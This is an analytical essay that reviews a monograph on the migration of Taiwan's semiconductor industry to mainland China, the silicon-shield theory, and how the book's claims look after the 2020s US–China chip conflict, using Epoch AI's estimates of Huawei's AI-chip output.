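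The risk justified precautions, but the Pentagon's advisers did not think it required the military to make all its own chips. In 2005 the board recommended managing the risk, because eliminating it would cost too much even if it were possible. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a later task force rejected a Pentagon-owned foundry because of its cost. The task force wanted access to commercial foundries, with safeguards that did not rely on trust alone.

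China had similar fears about American chips. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, official Chinese media insinuated that American chip companies had helped the US National Security Agency collect data abroad. The China Story's *Semiconductors, Supply Chains, and the Fate of Taiwan* points out that no public evidence supported this. The insinuation still supports Chu's view that insecurity affects all the parties, because a state can feel threatened by foreign chips even if no one has tampered with them.

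### Fear of losing supply

The Defense Science Board wrote that Japan had denied American chipmakers its most advanced manufacturing tools in the late 1980s. A hostile government with enough foundries could withhold chips in the same way. Natural disasters could also interrupt supply. An earthquake in September 1999 shut every factory in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's wafer fabrication. The factories restarted within weeks, but a stronger earthquake could have disrupted supply for years. The board expected a war in the Taiwan Strait to have similar consequences.

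The earthquake and the war would threaten American supplies even if every Taiwanese chipmaker had kept its production in Taiwan. Only a Chinese embargo becomes more dangerous as production moves to the mainland. In 2005 China had 8 per cent of foundry capacity, mostly in older technology, so it did not have much to withhold. Building some fabs outside Taiwan might even have made supplies safer in an earthquake.

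China was far more dependent. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* estimates that Chinese companies could make only about 6 per cent of the chips the country's consumer-electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70 per cent of the shortfall. Washington's later restrictions on supplies to Chinese companies showed that Beijing had been right to worry. So Chu was right to include China among the insecure parties, a point missing from the Pentagon's argument.

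But the migration probably did not cause China's insecurity. China already imported most of its chips before the Taiwanese came, and every fab built in China reduced that dependence a little. The best reply is that the fabs created a new dependence. An advanced plant needs foreign machines, software and materials, so the more successful SMIC became, the more it had to lose if foreign governments cut these off. Still, without SMIC, China would have had to import even more finished chips and would probably have been less secure.

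### Can dependence protect Taiwan?

In the theory of the silicon shield, dependence protects Taiwan because the world's need for its chips deters an attack. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term in a book of that name. According to Liu, Addison argued that the United States and other advanced economies would want to prevent an attack that might disrupt their supply of electronics. In another version of the theory, China is deterred by its own reliance on Taiwan's chip industry. An invasion would probably ruin that industry, because fabs require steady supplies of power, water and materials as well as highly trained staff.

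Chu's fourth kind of insecurity and the shield are compatible. If Beijing fears losing Taiwanese chips, it has a reason not to attack, so China's insecurity makes Taiwan safer. But Beijing also has a reason to end its dependence. ISDP (2025) reports that industrial espionage has intensified as China has tried to rely less on Taiwan. The China Story argues that American restrictions can weaken the shield too, because China has less to lose from a war if it has already lost access to TSMC's best chips.

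Critics also doubt that the shield works. *Taiwan Strait and the Semiconductor Crisis* (2025) observes that China has held aggressive military drills around the island despite its reliance on Taiwanese chips, and concludes that security and sovereignty often outweigh economic ties. This is a good argument against expecting chips to prevent military pressure, but a weaker one against the claim that they help to prevent an invasion, which would damage the fabs far more than a drill does. An opinion piece in Townhall (2025) argues that TSMC's dominance favours Beijing, since seizing Taiwan would hurt American companies and supply chains. The prospect of such harm could make Washington more willing to defend the island or more afraid of a fight over it, and the theory does not predict which.

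There is no direct way to measure whether chips have deterred China from invading Taiwan, because American forces or the difficulty of an invasion across the sea may also explain its restraint. If the shield does work, it depends on China being unable to replace what Taiwan makes. The fabs that Taiwanese companies openly built on the mainland in the 2000s hardly affected this, since they used old technology. The engineers who helped to build SMIC probably mattered more, because they gave China its best chance of eventually doing without TSMC.

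## How the book was received and how its claims look after the 2020s chip conflict

Routledge published *The East Asian Computer Chip War* with endorsements from three specialists. Adam Segal praised its "depth and rigor". Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California San Diego wrote that Chu had illuminated a "dimly understood corner" of relations between China and Taiwan, and the Cambridge professor Peter Nolan called the book "path-breaking". Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Nolan also wrote the foreword, so the praise is weak evidence of how a critical reader would judge the argument, though it does show what specialists thought was new. Cheung and Nolan admired Chu's access to people inside the industry. Segal came closest to endorsing her second claim, writing that the migration had "complicated" security relations among the three governments. None of them judged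 how much of China's chip industry the Taiwanese had built.

Journal reviews of the monograph are hard to find. A 2017 review in The China Quarterly is about a different book, which Chu edited with Scott Kastner.

### What others cite the book for

According to Chu's biography in Lin's transcript, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, cited the monograph in its 2016 annual report as "the authoritative work on the topic". Nathan Associates' *Beyond Borders* (2016), a study the association received that year, does cite Chu. It lists a page of her fifth chapter among six unranked sources for its account of China, in a single endnote. If this is the citation described in the biography, "authoritative" is much too strong.

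The account of China that cites Chu is more useful to her case than the compliment, because it has evidence about chip design, where the effect of the migration was least clear. According to Nathan Associates, several Taiwanese design firms invested in China after 2000, largely for access to engineers, and trained designers there. In a 2004 survey of 124 design firms in Shanghai, Taiwanese investors owned 17 per cent outright and had a stake in another 22 per cent. The migration therefore reached design as well as manufacturing, though we cannot tell from these percentages how big the firms were or whether any later became leaders.

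Nathan Associates presented China's growth as an example of what a country gains by joining the global supply chain, and recommended open trade. Chu had described much the same growth as a source of insecurity for three governments.

Two later academic works also use the book mainly for facts about the industry. Mok's (2023) Leiden master's thesis, *Why is Taiwan successful in holding a key position*, takes from Chu a ranking of the motives for the migration. Access to the Chinese market and to Chinese engineers came first. Subsidies, tax relief, lower costs and political motives, including a desire to contribute to China's rise, were secondary. People with that desire presumably did not think of China as an adversary.

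Mok also criticises Chu for attributing the migration to market forces, which leaves out the chip industry's place in Taiwan's security strategy and the question of why the state "seems to just let it happen". The complaint about the state is partly unfair, because Taipei banned chip production on the mainland for years and Chu had written an article about how companies evaded such rules. But companies' motives cannot explain why the government gave way in 2002, so Mok is right that a full account also needs a theory of the Taiwanese state.

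The other work is Harjani's *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry* (2024), a paper from a Singaporean research school. Harjani blames China's state-dominated institutions for its weakness in advanced chips. When setting out the problem, Harjani cites Chu for the falling cost of chips and for Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years. Harjani cites the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) for China's struggle to make advanced chips.

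Journals did review Miller's *Chip War*, which is easy to confuse with Chu's book because of its title. Krammer reviewed it for the Journal of International Business Policy. Another review, *Chip War* (2023), in Institutions and Economies, describes a history that runs from William Shockley's theoretical work in 1945 to the present rivalry between the United States and China. Chu covers a much smaller subject in greater depth, one movement of companies and people and its effects on three governments. Miller's wider scope is an advantage for understanding the conflict of the 2020s because it includes the makers of chipmaking machines, but Chu is still the better guide to how engineers from Taiwan came to run fabs in Shanghai.

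### Two readings of the 2020s

In 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, and in 2022 Washington imposed much wider export controls on China's chip industry. Taiwan tightened its laws against leaking technology and poaching engineers.

These events seem to support Chu's argument. The foundry that Taiwanese engineers had helped build was now important enough for Washington to single out. China had feared losing its foreign suppliers, and began to lose them. Taiwan's government decided that engineers were taking know-how off the island, and legislated in an area where most of the island's information-technology firms had resisted legislation two decades earlier. All three governments felt insecure at once, as Chu had argued. No one would have expected that from the Pentagon's simpler account of American loss and Chinese gain.

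American pressure built up gradually. A company on the Entity List can still buy controlled goods if its supplier gets a licence, and Harjani reports that Washington approved 94 per cent of applications for Chinese companies in 2020, 88 per cent in 2021 and almost 70 per cent in 2022.

On another reading, the events of the 2020s changed the problem. Chu studied the movement of people, money and know-how across the Taiwan Strait. The most advanced manufacturing never moved across it, and Chinese foundries are now limited mainly by their access to foreign equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer, and export controls keep them out of China. According to a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip plans by the research group Epoch AI, China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines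 until after 2030. Experienced Taiwanese engineers could bring SMIC within a generation of the leaders when it was able to buy suitable machines, but they cannot make up for the lack of EUV machines.

State funding has also grown. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started with about $18 billion in 2014 and added about $28 billion in 2019. Together that is about 28 times the budget of the Grace foundry, one of the big ventures of the first migration. But money is not decisive by itself, so equipment is the stronger part of this reading. Chu pointed out in 2022 that Wuhan Hongxin and Tsinghua Unigroup had both collapsed despite state support.

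Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also supports this claim. Epoch AI cites analysts who took the chip apart and found that TSMC had made its computing silicon and that the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had made its memory. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large quantities of both. As with Phytium's processors, a Chinese company got what it needed from a Taiwanese foundry, and keeping Taiwanese engineers at home would not have prevented it.

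The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the book. Chu's account of who would feel insecure and about what has held up very well. The migration explains a good deal about how SMIC began, but much less about what limits it today.

At a round-table in March 2022, Chu still saw companies as the main actors. She thought American and European subsidies would not change the industry's broad geography soon, because each company's board would decide where to build. Alex Capri, a trade specialist at the same event, expected well-designed subsidies to bring the production of strategic chips back over time.

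### "I think the prospect is zero"

DIGITIMES also asked Chu whether China could develop its own chip technology and whether the United States could stop it. She distinguished between consuming advanced chips, which China did on a huge scale, and being a leading producer of them. She did not think China would catch up any time soon, saying, "In fact, I think the prospect is zero."

Chu gave four reasons: export controls, mismanaged state funds, a shortage of engineers and low spending on research. By one account from 2019, the whole Chinese chip sector spent less on research than Intel did. She also saw opportunities. European suppliers such as ASML were keen to sell to China, and American investors and chip companies took part in about 58 deals in the Chinese industry between 2017 and 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous four years.

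The best evidence against her forecast is SMIC's newest process, N+3, which makes Huawei's flagship Kirin 9030 processor. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet ones and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. Even so, Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process.

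But N+3 is still well behind the leaders. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found the closest wires on SMIC's chip to be 32.5 nanometres apart, a tighter spacing than in Intel's 18A process. But SMIC's transistors were 38 per cent less dense than Intel's, so wire spacing alone makes its process look more advanced than it is. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the processor is also much less efficient than its global peers.

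SMIC has fallen further behind the leading chipmakers since Chu did her research. In mid-2008 it was one generation behind them, and in 2022 Capri said that China was "chasing a moving target". SMIC now makes 7-nanometre chips, while TSMC makes 3-nanometre ones. The 5-nanometre generation lies in between, so by these labels SMIC is at least two generations behind.

The gap is wider in AI chips. Epoch AI measures total output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power on paper. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. These are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, together with the specifications of the chips and processes:

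| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of one chip, in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre in the most advanced process used | 113 million (SMIC N+3) | 224 million (TSMC N3P) |

Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, partly because Huawei depends on SMIC. The 910C had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, whereas the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because larger pieces are more likely to contain defects, a serious problem on a less mature process.

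Memory is currently an even tighter constraint. The most powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but only about 240,000 of them use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and most of the rest depend on a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Memory production is a quite different branch of the industry from the foundries that the Taiwanese helped to develop.

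Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's best hope of narrowing the gap is to stack layers of computing circuits, which would fit more transistors into the same area without a finer manufacturing process. But it does not plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to do something similar in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is unlikely to catch up because export controls limit its most important ways of improving.

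Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a similar picture of what China has already built. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and should reach about 141,000 in early 2028. The data centre is one of China's largest, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

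Comparing two sites cannot measure the gap between two countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, so China has more than two-fifths of the American total. The figures include data centres not used for AI, but they suggest that China lacks good chips much more than it lacks buildings or electricity.

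Chu's forecast has therefore been right for more than four years and will probably stay right for the rest of the decade. Still, "zero" was too confident for a forecast without a date. She had named export controls as an obstacle, but that obstacle became far bigger after her forecast, when Washington imposed broad controls in 2022.

Washington could also narrow the gap again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That would help Chinese AI companies compete, but it would not mean China had caught up in making chips. The same article says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. This seems far too pessimistic, because on Epoch AI's figures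 a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's.

### Capable enough for what?

A chipmaker can be years behind the leaders and still be good enough for most of its customers. SMIC, which is not at the leading edge, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, and Chinese customers accounted for 90.8 per cent of sales. Industry observers told the newspaper that China's switch to domestic chips was now irreversible, whatever Washington did. The sales figures cannot prove that, because some of these customers might go back to foreign suppliers if allowed.

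AI is a harder test for Chinese chips. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the race to build AI models, but Chinese AI companies don't depend on Chinese chips alone, so this doesn't show that the chips are good enough for AI. Epoch AI finds that these companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

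Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems already links 384 chips, and it planned to ship another with 8,192 by the end of 2026, whereas Nvidia's standard system has 72. In systems this large, data going to a distant chip has to pass through several shared connections, which can become congested, so they work best when software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but thinks there is too little evidence from real use to say that they make up for weaker chips.

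China has long been able to make the chips that much military equipment needs, since defence electronics often rely on older types that SMIC was already making in 2008. Chu's fear in 2013 that the chip industry's migration to China would help the PLA is therefore consistent with her statement in 2022 that China had no prospect of catching up. Large AI models are the main exception, since any military use of them would need large numbers of advanced chips, which China is still short of.
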